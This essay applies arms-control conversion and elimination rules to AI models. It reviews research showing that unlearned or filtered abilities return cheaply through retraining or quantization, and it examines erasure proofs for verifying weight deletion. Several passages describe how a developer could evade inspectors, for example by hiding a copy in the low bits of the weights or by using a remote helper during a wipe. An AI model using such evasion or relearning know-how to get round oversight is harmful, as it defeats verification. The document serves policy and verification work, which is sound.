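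Both of the stricter standards depend on how hard restoration is, which the owner usually knows best. The Air Force published its estimate almost nine years after it had converted the first B-52H, too late to affect the count. Under a treaty, inspectors could learn this earlier by watching and timing the owner as it restored one converted item. Few air forces would welcome that, because it would reveal how their nuclear equipment fits together. With an AI model, the developer could make a copy, let approved testers try to retrain it inside a sealed computer system, and then delete it.

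## Whether a capability removed from a model stays removed

Researchers have run small versions of that retraining test for several years. They have tested most of the changes a developer might offer as a conversion, including making a model smaller, making it forget a subject and keeping the subject out of its training. For each change, a treaty partner would want to know how much of the ability remains and how much retraining would restore it, ideally as a share of the original training.

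### How much ability survives compression

Quantization rounds every weight to one of a limited set of values. A weight stored in 16 bits can take 65,536 values, one stored in 4 bits can take 16, and one stored in 2 bits only four. The rounding does less damage than one might expect, because a model adds up thousands of weighted signals at each step and many of the rounding errors cancel out.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that reasoning models lost little accuracy with 4-bit weights. Average scores fell by 1.36 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights and by 0.82 points for a larger one. With 3-bit weights, the losses were 3 points or more, which the study classes as risky. Losses are largest in small models. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), most losses on reasoning tests with 4-bit weights were below 4 points for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, but the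 4-billion-weight version did much worse on competition mathematics.

Newer methods use fewer bits. *ThinkBit* (2026) compressed a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model to about 2 bits per weight. The model still scored 73.0 on a standard mathematics test, down from 91.2, but its score on harder competition problems fell from 41.4 to 12.3. Training can also recover some of the ability lost to rounding. In *Right On Q* (2026), a 2-bit model trained on its own answers scored 46.6 percent on a coding test, up from 28.3 percent with an earlier training method.

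The damage from pruning, which can remove single weights or whole blocks of them, is more uneven. In *UniComp* (2026), an 8-billion-weight Llama model pruned by one common method kept 83.66 percent of its performance on tests of factual knowledge but only 40.15 percent on reasoning. This is the opposite of what a treaty concerned with nerve agents would need, because factual knowledge survives best. However, *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that broad knowledge held up better than rare, detailed knowledge, which presumably includes the chemistry of nerve agents. It also warns that a good average score can hide the loss of a particular ability. By the same logic, a poor average could hide a dangerous ability that survived.

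Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. All the experts must be kept in memory even though most are idle at any moment, so developers delete those they can spare.

*REAP the Experts* (2025) removed a quarter of the experts from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model, and its average coding score barely changed, from 0.580 to 0.585. Removing half lowered it to 0.515. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models could lose about half their experts and still match the originals, but scores fell more steeply when more were removed. Those models ran in a 4-bit format, so they were both quantized and pruned.

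Other models lose more performance when pruned. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) pruned six models by half. Four kept between 83 and 88 percent of their performance, and the other two kept 61 and 66 percent. In *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026), the fairly small DeepSeek-V2-Lite solved 21.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems after half its experts were removed, compared with about 38 percent after lighter pruning.

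### Why a smaller model should still count

The share of a model that a developer removes is a poor guide to how much capability remains. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) removed two of the eight experts from each layer of the model Mixtral. One way of choosing them preserved 98 percent of the model's accuracy, and another preserved 63 percent.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme case. Deleting three particular experts, out of several thousand, from a Qwen3 model raised its perplexity to 59.86, meaning it had become very bad at predicting text. Deleting three others left perplexity at 8.71. A developer could therefore cripple that model while barely changing its file size.

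A reduction in size is not a sound reason to remove a model from coverage. A 140-gigabyte model stored at 4 bits with half its weights removed would fill 17.5 gigabytes, an eighth of the original, and might still do most of what the original did. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* points out that removing whole experts does not even reduce the computation per token, because the router still picks the same number of experts. Very heavy pruning can ruin a model, but inspectors would have to test the model to confirm this, and the developer would probably still have the original.

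### Hiding an ability and removing it

Unlearning is at least meant to remove the ability itself. *K-Bench* (2026) divides unlearning methods into those that change the weights and those that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for instance by altering its inputs or filtering its reasoning. A developer can switch off the second kind, so a treaty should give no credit for it.

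Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compare three approaches that change the weights:

- **Gradient difference** trains the model to predict text on the unwanted subject worse, while training it to keep predicting other text well.
- **Entropy maximisation** trains the model to spread its guesses evenly over all possible next tokens when the subject comes up, so that its answers carry no information.
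- **Representation misdirection**, or RMU, pushes the model's internal signals in a random direction when it reads about the subject, and holds them steady for everything else.

All three can make a model fail a test. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether the knowledge had gone or had only become harder to reach. They define removal strictly. Suppose a model has to unlearn whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The procedure has removed the answer only if the resulting weights would reveal nothing about which year was correct:

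I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate how much removed knowledge remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by experiment. They made a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. They chose facts that gave little or no help in guessing one another, so retraining on some could hardly teach the model the rest. Any untrained facts that came back had presumably stayed in the weights. For knowledge from the original training, the model recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy it had before unlearning, whichever unlearning method they tried.

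That percentage slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80 percent on four-option questions, a recovery of 88 percent would mean a score of about 70 percent. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, so roughly 83 percent of the knowledge would have returned, which is still a very poor result for unlearning.

Sometimes the knowledge returns without retraining. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), a model that had kept 13 percent of the unwanted knowledge had about 89 percent of it again after quantization, which rounds a model's weights to lower precision. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, so coarse rounding can erase the change. If this happens to enough weights, the rounded model is nearly the same as the original. For example, with weights between −1 and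 1, 4-bit rounding has steps of 0.125, so an original weight of 0.30 and an unlearned weight of 0.31 both become 0.25.

*KUDA* (2026) addresses this problem with an unlearning method whose effect largely survived 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, though the model became somewhat less useful in general at 4 bits. Inspectors should still test a converted model at every precision its owner might use, because the owner could otherwise pass the test honestly at 16 bits and then accidentally restore the ability by quantizing the model to save memory.

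### Two models that behave alike

Lee and colleagues showed that even perfect behaviour on a test is weak evidence that a capability has been removed. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically indistinguishable in both languages. When they later taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the hidden skill was multiplication and division.

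A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs, later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model had. Training fresh weights to copy a model's behaviour seems not to transfer its hidden abilities, and this mostly held when the copied model had gone through ordinary unlearning.

Since training a fresh model is expensive, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

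new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the model is completely random. After adding the noise, the developer trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning about as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60 to 80 percent as much computation. On a real 2-billion-weight model, the researchers had the computing power for far less of this imitation training. The method still slowed relearning there, but it also lowered a general-knowledge score by 4.88 percent.

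This is the best evidence that a developer can convert an existing model durably, but few developers would want to pay more than half the price of a new model for the conversion. Full distillation would also make inspection harder, because comparing weights would not link the new model to its source. Inspectors would need to watch the distillation to know which covered model the new one was meant to replace.

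Methods that need less compute have improved only incrementally. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduced how much accuracy returned after retraining but did not eliminate the recovery. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) retrained several unlearned models from a starting accuracy of about 40 percent on questions about dangerous knowledge. Models unlearned with its own method generally recovered more slowly than the others, but their accuracy still rose substantially with more training. The paper therefore claims greater resistance to recovery, not irreversible deletion.

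Retraining can restore a removed capability even when it doesn't concern the forbidden subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on separate, harmless data. A developer could therefore accidentally undo a model's conversion with a routine update, whereas routine maintenance cannot make a converted B-52H nuclear-capable again. A treaty would have to require a new test after each update or forbid updates to converted models.

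### Leaving the dangerous material out

A developer can avoid having to remove a dangerous capability by keeping the relevant material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter, a list of keywords, removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training set. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

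They then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid an alternative method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals.

The filtered models lacked dangerous information but could still use it when somebody supplied it, and they did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. No combination of defences in the study withstood retraining and supplied passages together. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". That overstates the findings, and the paper itself concedes that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount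 of fine-tuning.

Filtering resembles building a different aircraft more than converting one. The developer decides to filter before training, pays for a complete training run, and gets a model that never had the ability. The usual counting rules fit such a model poorly. A rule based on ancestry might never count it, because it would have no covered ancestor, while a rule based on computation would count it the same as an otherwise identical unfiltered model. A treaty could instead give it a lower status if inspectors could tell it apart, as START did for bombers that had never carried long-range cruise missiles. Inspectors could check the training records, which is more promising than questioning the model, because a model may have an ability that its answers don't reveal.

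Some newer methods fall between filtering and conversion. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia so that most of what it learned about biology went into a small, designated set of weights. Setting those weights to zero removed much of that knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) used removable modules in models with up to 5 billion weights and got results close to those of filtering.

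A developer can use such a method to get a restricted model and an unrestricted one from a single training run. This is commercially attractive because trusted customers can have the full version, but it creates a problem for a treaty. Outsiders would find it hard to retrain the restricted model to regain the missing capability, while the developer could restore it at once from the part it had kept.

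### What restoration costs

The table compares retraining with original training. "Restored" means the model again predicted text or protein sequences in the removed subject as well as a model that had learned the subject normally. The shares are calculated from each study's figures.

| Study and method | Original training | Retraining | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, RMU | 3.7 billion tokens | Restored after 13 million | 0.35% |
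| Shilov and colleagues, filtering | 3.7 billion tokens | Restored after 85–92 million | 2.3–2.5% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | About 20.6 billion tokens | Restored after 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and RMU | About 20.6 billion tokens | Restored after 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | About 20.6 billion tokens | Restored after 2.09 million | 0.01% |
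| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | About 5.7 × 10²¹ operations | Restored after 1.4–2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.25–0.4% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 550 billion tokens | Resisted up to 305 million | About 0.06% |

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their suppression method interrupts ordinary training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins out of the pretraining data for models that predict protein sequences.

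The studies used different subjects, filters and model sizes, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between them. Shilov and colleagues' figures count only the biology tokens, which made up half of the retraining data, so the full amounts are twice as large, or 5 percent at most. Every result in the table is therefore far below the European Commission's threshold of one third of the original computation, so an outside company could restore any of these abilities without becoming a provider.

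Restoring a removed capability costs very little. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model, with 3 billion weights, for less than $80 of chip time. They estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, though O'Brien and colleagues' own results are stronger evidence that such an attack is cheap than that it fully succeeds. The Air Force's figure of $150,000 for each B-52H is more than a thousand times higher.

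O'Brien and colleagues reply that data may be the real obstacle. The biology documents and test questions they used had cost their makers over $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. This is a good argument about criminals and amateurs, but it is much weaker for the developer that did the filtering, because that developer has already identified the relevant documents and only needed to keep them.

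It is unclear whether larger models will be harder to restore. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. But as models grew, the retraining needed to catch up shrank as a share of the original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein models.

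The disagreement may arise partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models show how much this matters. From their smallest model to their largest, the number of tokens needed for restoration rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million, but fell from about 0.017 to 0.010 percent of the original training tokens, because the original training had grown even faster. All of these models are far smaller than those a treaty would cover.

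### From failing a test to losing an ability

A developer claiming credit for a conversion would probably argue that skilled testers had spent weeks trying to get the model to help with a nerve agent and had failed, so it had lost the ability and should no longer be counted. One familiar weakness of this argument is that test scores depend on how hard the testers try. But the argument would fail even with perfect testers. Lee and colleagues' models gave nearly the same outputs but differed greatly in how quickly they could learn Korean. A treaty partner also has to worry about what the owner could turn the model into within a month, which a test of its current abilities doesn't measure.

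The developer could let testers try to restore the ability by retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that a model which resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the internal mechanisms for the ability. Such resistance is much better evidence than a model's failure to show the ability when prompted. Failed attempts still cannot rule out a cheaper method that nobody has tried, so the testers would need a budget well above the minimum restoration cost set by the treaty.

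Another objection is that a clever enough model might infer what the filter removed. A reader told O'Brien in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge cannot be very smart, since it should generalise from ordinary chemistry and biology. O'Brien also finds it hard to reconcile the encouraging results on filtering with negative ones from OpenAI.

The protein experiments give some support to both sides. The models became good at predicting a viral family only after training on sequences from that family. On a different task, judging the effects of mutations in viruses, training on permitted non-viral data closed 63 percent of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. A model that can reason at length and search the scientific literature might close more of such a gap, but O'Brien and colleagues' experiments on 6.9-billion-weight models could not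 have tested this.

An arms control treaty constrains a model's owner, who has the weights, data and chips, and could retrain the model to restore a hidden ability in a few hours. Defenders of unlearning can fairly say that it was never meant to stop the owner. If a company keeps its weights secret, its customers cannot retrain the model, so hiding an ability from them may be enough.

Even the strictest of the three standards of reversibility, that restoring an ability be no easier than creating it from nothing, offers less protection for models than it did for weapons. Ordinary unlearning fails this standard, while careful filtering and full distillation come close to passing. Passing would mean a great deal for a bomber, but a model that already has a broad scientific education can be cheap to teach one more subject, even one it never knew. A treaty on models would therefore need to set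 an absolute minimum cost or time for restoration, and on the published evidence, most conversions would not meet a demanding minimum.

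## Elimination, and the copies that survive a model's conversion

Retraining can restore an ability that a developer has removed from a model. A developer who kept a copy of the original model can also load that copy, however thorough the conversion was. How long a conversion lasts therefore depends partly on what happens to the original, and the closest arms control precedent for disposing of an original is elimination.

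An owner could eliminate an item under START without destroying all of it, as long as the item could no longer serve its original purpose. A mobile launcher that could no longer launch missiles could still be used as a truck, and a submarine could return to sea with a new section of hull in place of its launch tubes.

### The moment a weapon stopped counting

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination* identifies the step at which each kind of weapon stopped being subject to START's main limits. Bombers and submarines reached that step well before the owner had finished the work.

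| Item | Step that ended its count | What the owner still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Door removed or destroyed, and silo dug out to at least 8 metres or blown up to at least 6 | Leave the hole visible to satellites for 90 days before filling it |
| Submarine launchers | All launch-tube hatches removed, with the outer fairings around them | Cut out the missile section within 270 days of starting, or the tubes and surrounding hull within 180 |
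| Heavy bomber | Tail cut from the fuselage | Cut off the wings and cut the fuselage in two within 60 days, then leave the remains on view for 90 days or until an inspection |
| Road-mobile launcher | Launching mechanism and supports destroyed, and chassis shortened | Never reattach the removed pieces |

A bomber stopped counting toward its owner's treaty limit after a single cut. The cut had to be somewhere that was obviously not an assembly joint, so that mechanics could not bolt the tail back on. The American commentary explains that the 60-day deadline for finishing the destruction was meant to prevent a build-up of bombers that no longer counted but were not yet destroyed.

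START relied on satellites for much of the checking. Inspectors had no right to watch a silo being destroyed, but the owner first had to move missiles and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away to make satellite images easier to interpret. Inspectors did watch the destruction of mobile missiles and their launchers. For bombers, they could come at the beginning or the end of the elimination, because the whole process took too long to observe.

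These procedures depended on the weapon's design. The B-2 has no tail to cut off, so the parties agreed not to eliminate any bomber of that kind until the consultative commission had settled on another method.

START's ban on reattaching pieces of a launcher came from experience with the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Soviet crews completed the required procedure on launchers for one of the banned missiles, the SS-23, and then welded sections back onto some of the vehicles. Soviet negotiators still wanted to reuse military vehicles in the civilian economy, so START let owners keep them but prohibited welding the sections back on. A developer could similarly delete a model's file in front of inspectors and then restore it from a backup.

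Under START, an owner that judged it had lost a weapon in an accident notified the other side, and the weapon stopped counting from the date of the accident. A weapon damaged beyond repair still had to go through the elimination procedure, including any inspection. A treaty on AI models should not copy the rule on accidental loss, because a developer whose model is stolen normally still has it, and the theft adds a copy. If a developer reports that a storage system has failed, inspectors have no wreckage to confirm the loss.

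### Two files where there was one

Converting a model leaves the original file in place, so a treaty on AI models would need a rule about originals, which arms control treaties never needed.

Suppose a treaty allows a country ten covered models and the country has ten. A developer there removes the knowledge of nerve agents from one of them, so the country's count under the treaty falls to nine. The developer then trains a new covered model to fill the vacant place. If it kept a copy of the converted model's original version, the country now has eleven covered models, but only ten are counted under the treaty. The developer could repeat this every year. Bomber conversions under START did not create this problem, because converting a bomber left no unconverted original to keep.

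Conversion therefore lowers a country's holdings only if the developer deletes every unmodified copy. Otherwise, the treaty would need to keep counting the original. Deletion is much harder to verify than cutting up a bomber, though the two seem equivalent.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers models so dangerous that governments might want none of them to exist. He points out that ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights over many chips and saves many checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. Even tamper-proof records of the training might not account for every copy. A developer could extract the weights through a side channel, a physical signal that a chip gives off as it works, much more easily than an outsider could. Barnett concludes that verifiable deletion of weights "is an unsolved problem".

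The developer might not even need to keep a whole copy. If a conversion changed only one block containing 0.5 percent of a 70-billion-weight model, the developer could save that block's old values in about 0.7 gigabytes and later put them back, restoring the original exactly. Inspectors looking for a 140-gigabyte file could miss one that small.

### How to prove that a memory is empty

Computer scientists can use a proof of secure erasure to show that a particular machine has erased its memory. The inspector has the machine fill its entire memory with random-looking data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each answer. A machine that secretly kept a model would not have room for all the data, so it would eventually fail to answer.

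Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, worked out how many questions an inspector needs. Leaving aside a negligible term, and assuming a cheater that does not guess, their result is:

chance of passing ≤ (share of the data actually stored) ^ (number of questions)

A device that hides 6 kilobytes in a 100-kilobyte memory has room for 94 percent of the data, so its chance of answering 112 questions correctly is less than one in a thousand. By the same formula, it would take about 100 questions to detect, with the same confidence, a one-terabyte model hidden on a server with 15 terabytes of disk. Detecting a 35-gigabyte model on those disks would take about 3,000 questions, which is only a few seconds of questioning if each answer takes a millisecond.

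A machine could also cheat by getting the answers from another machine. Most earlier methods assumed that nobody outside could communicate with the machine during the test. Bursuc and colleagues require only that outside help be too slow to arrive before the time limit. They designed their method for small, cheap devices that might contain malware, and they distinguish it from erasure that would prevent a forensic laboratory from recovering the data.

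Sending the data to a large machine can take hours, so a faster-starting method sends only a short seed. The machine calculates the rest using a hash function, with each value depending on earlier ones. The calculation has to be long enough that the machine cannot discard a value and recalculate it in time when the inspector asks for it.

### Tests on AI hardware

The most relevant practical work is samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, an undated post from the engineering company Amodo Design. In the first test, on a small hobby computer called a Raspberry Pi 5, a program overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's 2 gigabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive.

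The next tests measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 AI chips could do the calculations. A simple version would have taken about 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes, because the machine had to calculate about 2,000 times as many values as it stored. Splitting the memory into smaller pieces made this much faster. samdorey estimates that one tray of a newer Nvidia system, the GB200, would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

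Disks take much longer to fill. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged only about 160 when filled, which took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might shorten this. Both GB200 times are extrapolations from smaller hardware.

The estimates assume that a question and its answer take at most one millisecond to travel between the inspector and the machine. The post calls this a safe overestimate for a modern data centre, and it is safe for calculating how much a cheating machine could recompute. But if an inspector actually allowed a full millisecond, a helper up to 100 kilometres away could supply the answer, because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in that time. Inspectors would need to set a much tighter limit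 or disconnect the cables.

All the connected machines also have to be wiped at the same time, because otherwise a developer could move the model between them as the inspectors worked through the building. Network switches have memory too, but the post leaves the problem of wiping them to later work. Its target is to leave less than one gigabyte unwiped on each system, which is too little for a complete large model but enough for the 0.7 gigabytes of old values in the earlier example.

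### What a clean machine does not rule out

A successful test shows that the memory of one machine contained almost nothing except the inspector's data at that moment. Inspectors also need to know how much memory the machine has, because an undeclared drive inside the case could hold the model throughout the test. The test cannot rule out copies stored outside the machine, such as on a drive in somebody's desk. Inspectors could use an ancestry test to identify a hidden copy they had already found, but not to locate one.

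Research on monitoring declared data centres has the same limitation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to record what goes into and out of a group of AI chips, but it does not cover undeclared computers. That is a reasonable limit on its scope, but a developer who wanted to keep an original would naturally keep it somewhere undeclared.

The converted model could also hide a copy of the original. It has to survive the wipe, so somebody must store it elsewhere and reload it afterwards. Large models often still work at 4 bits per weight, so a developer could probably put a 4-bit copy of the original into the least important bits of a converted 16-bit model, hiding 35 gigabytes inside a 140-gigabyte file. Inspectors could prevent this by rounding the converted weights before reloading them. They would then have to test the model again, because rounding can bring back knowledge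 that unlearning had suppressed.

Erasure proofs would be most useful at a site that inspectors had sealed before training began. If the inspectors had recorded everything that left the site and later wiped every machine inside it, they would have fairly good evidence that no copy remained. They would lack that evidence for a model trained before the treaty, because copies could have left the site before they arrived. A treaty could reasonably give full credit for deleting a model only if inspectors had monitored it since the start of training.

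### Are the weights too large to hide?

One reply is that the most capable models are large and few sites can run them. Barnett himself reports that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that centre closely.

This would help with models that have never left such a site, but even large weights can be easy to move. By Barnett's figures, the weights of the leading open models total around one terabyte. They would fit on a single drive like the one in the Amodo Design test, and an ordinary 400-gigabit data-centre link could transfer them in 20 seconds. If inspectors limited the site's outgoing link to one megabit per second, the transfer would take about three months. Inspectors would still have to search people leaving the building for drives.

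The argument fails completely once a developer has published the weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody can recall a released model. A developer could still convert a published model and use the result, but the country should get no credit for eliminating the original.

### Hidden missiles and hidden models

Arms control has always operated despite the possibility of hidden weapons. START did not require countries to destroy warheads, or to destroy a missile when they destroyed its silo. The owner could keep the missile as a spare, and the treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles of the kind used in silos. The drafters concentrated on launchers because they are large, expensive and hard to move, and a spare missile was of little use without a launcher.

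The closest thing a model has to a launcher is the hardware that runs it. A treaty could tolerate some uncertainty about stored files if it controlled AI chips well. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett gives 10,000 to 100,000 chips as a plausible requirement for training a leading model, and only a few for running it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any concentration of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. The ban is mainly meant to prevent large training runs, and the agreement would let people go on using existing models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, just enough to hold a one-terabyte model. A hidden original could therefore run on an unmonitored cluster whose hardware cost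 about $500,000 in 2025.

How much this matters depends on what the model could do. One small cluster might be enough to get advice on making a nerve agent. A state running 1,000 such clusters for a large cyberattack campaign would need 16,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide. Controlling chips therefore works better against hidden models that are dangerous only in large numbers than against those that are dangerous even as a single copy.

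### Counting the original and the derivative separately

A treaty could avoid some of the difficulty by limiting only the models in use, not the files a developer has in storage. New START similarly distinguished between deployed and non-deployed weapons. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, when an owner took a missile out of its launcher, both became "non-deployed", and the owner had five days to report the change. Neither then counted toward the limits on deployed weapons, but the launcher still counted toward the limit of 800.

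Harack and colleagues describe a possible tool for checking which models are in use. Each chip would keep a permanent record of every model loaded into its memory, and inspectors could read the record later. They also suggest sending a timed challenge to all declared chips at once. Only a chip with the declared model already loaded could answer quickly enough. Parts of this approach are still speculative, and it would cover only chips that inspectors knew about. But it would let a developer show that it had stopped running the original on those chips without having to prove that the file no longer existed.

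Taking a model out of use deserves less credit than removing a missile from a silo, because a developer can reload the model in seconds or minutes. The treaty would still need rules for guarding stored originals, and probably a limit on how many a country could keep.

The simplest solution is to keep counting the original and decide separately whether the derivative counts. In the earlier example, the country would still have ten covered models after the conversion, and its developer could not train another without exceeding the limit. The treaty would not cover the converted model, so the developer could sell it, run it on ordinary servers or send it abroad, all of which the treaty might forbid for the original. That could be a strong incentive to convert. Because the original would still count, inspectors would not have to prove that every old copy was gone.

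But under this rule a country could not use conversion to meet a mandated reduction. If a treaty required it to cut its covered models from ten to seven, it would have to eliminate three, and it could offer convincing evidence of elimination only for models that inspectors had watched since training began.

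## A conversion procedure for AI models, tested on six cases

If a treaty keeps counting the original model and treats the derivative separately, someone still has to decide whether the derivative is covered. Published draft treaties on AI give little guidance on how to decide, because most of them limit training and provide no way for a model to leave coverage.

### What draft treaties do with modified models

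The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), its risk assessment framework addresses AI systems in general rather than the capabilities of general-purpose models. The convention therefore sets no threshold that such a model could cross by being modified.

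An early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), went much further. It would have had states prohibit the development, deployment, transfer and possession of dangerous AI systems, including any that pose severe risks to global or national security. A model that became dangerous through fine-tuning would fall under this ban regardless of which model it came from, and so would a stored copy. But the definition contains no test of danger, so it could not settle a disagreement between two governments about the same fine-tuned model.

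The most detailed draft is the one Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft limits training runs, which it defines as any process that optimises a model's weights by a learning or search method, so fine-tuning counts as a training run.

| Computation used in one run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
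|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Above 10²² | Report in advance, with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²³, for post-training | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴, for any training | Prohibited |

"Post-training" here means any training after a model's initial training, including all further training of models that existed before the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same limits.

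Scher and colleagues explain that post-training needs a stricter limit because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and openly released the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from using those models, but they could still stop large modifications.

Neither the draft's definitions nor its article on training mentions pruning, quantization or unlearning. Plain rounding of weights to 4 bits probably isn't a training run, because it involves no optimisation. Most unlearning would count as a training run, because it adjusts the weights by the same methods as other training. The draft would therefore judge an attempt to remove knowledge of nerve agents by the same criterion as an attempt to add it, which is only the amount of computation used.

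The draft would therefore ban the most promising way of making a model safe, unless its technical body used its power to exempt activities it considers safe. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the distillation method that best resisted relearning used at least 60 percent as much computation as training a new model. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that would be at least 3.6 × 10²⁵, or 36 times the draft's highest limit.

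The limits also apply to each run separately, and the article on training does not say how to add runs together. A developer could do 50 runs of 9 × 10²¹ operations each, totaling 4.5 × 10²³, without reporting any of them. START's ceiling on throw-weight prevented this kind of accumulation because every change was measured against the initial value.

In an online explanation of its thresholds, MIRI writes that it would ideally limit capabilities, but that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it might be too late. This argument is strong for new models but weaker for modified ones, because testers can examine the parent model before anyone changes it.

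Finke assumes a similar limit on training computation and discusses how the parties might raise it in steps. Each step would permit every training run below the new limit, whatever its purpose.

A 2026 proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, relies much less on fixed limits. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and to make all AI research public. Researchers in different countries could see one another's fine-tuning experiments. According to *total research transparency would be nice*, a government that disliked an experiment would raise it with the others, and they might agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this deal has no decision procedures. The objection seems especially fair for modified models, because governments could discuss two or three hard cases a year but would need a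 default rule for the hundreds of derivatives they never discussed.

### An illustrative procedure

The procedure below is an illustration that adapts arms control rules to the technical evidence on AI models, and its numbers are placeholders. No government or published draft appears to have proposed the procedure.

Suppose a treaty covers every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and any other model that passes an agreed test of dangerous ability. Each country may have ten covered models, and a public register lists them and their dangerous abilities. A derivative normally shares its parent's entry, so it does not count separately toward the limit. It needs its own entry once the computation used for all modifications exceeds a third of the original training computation. This is the European Commission's fraction, applied cumulatively.

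| Step | Rule | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of coverage | A derivative of a covered model counts until it has passed the steps below | START's counting by type |
| Notification | The developer logs every modification of a covered model, and gives 14 days' notice of one meant to end coverage | START's 30 days' notice before an elimination |
| First demonstration | Inspectors watch the first use of a conversion method on each family of models, and record the file's hash before and after every conversion | New START's exhibitions |
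| Testing | The other party has 30 days to test the original and the converted model, at every numerical precision in use | START's 20-day viewing period |
| Reversibility standard | Testers get the developer's own data and 1 percent of the original computation, and fail to restore the ability | The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on converted factories |
| Continued reporting | The original still counts, and the converted model needs a new test after each update | New START's repeat inspections |
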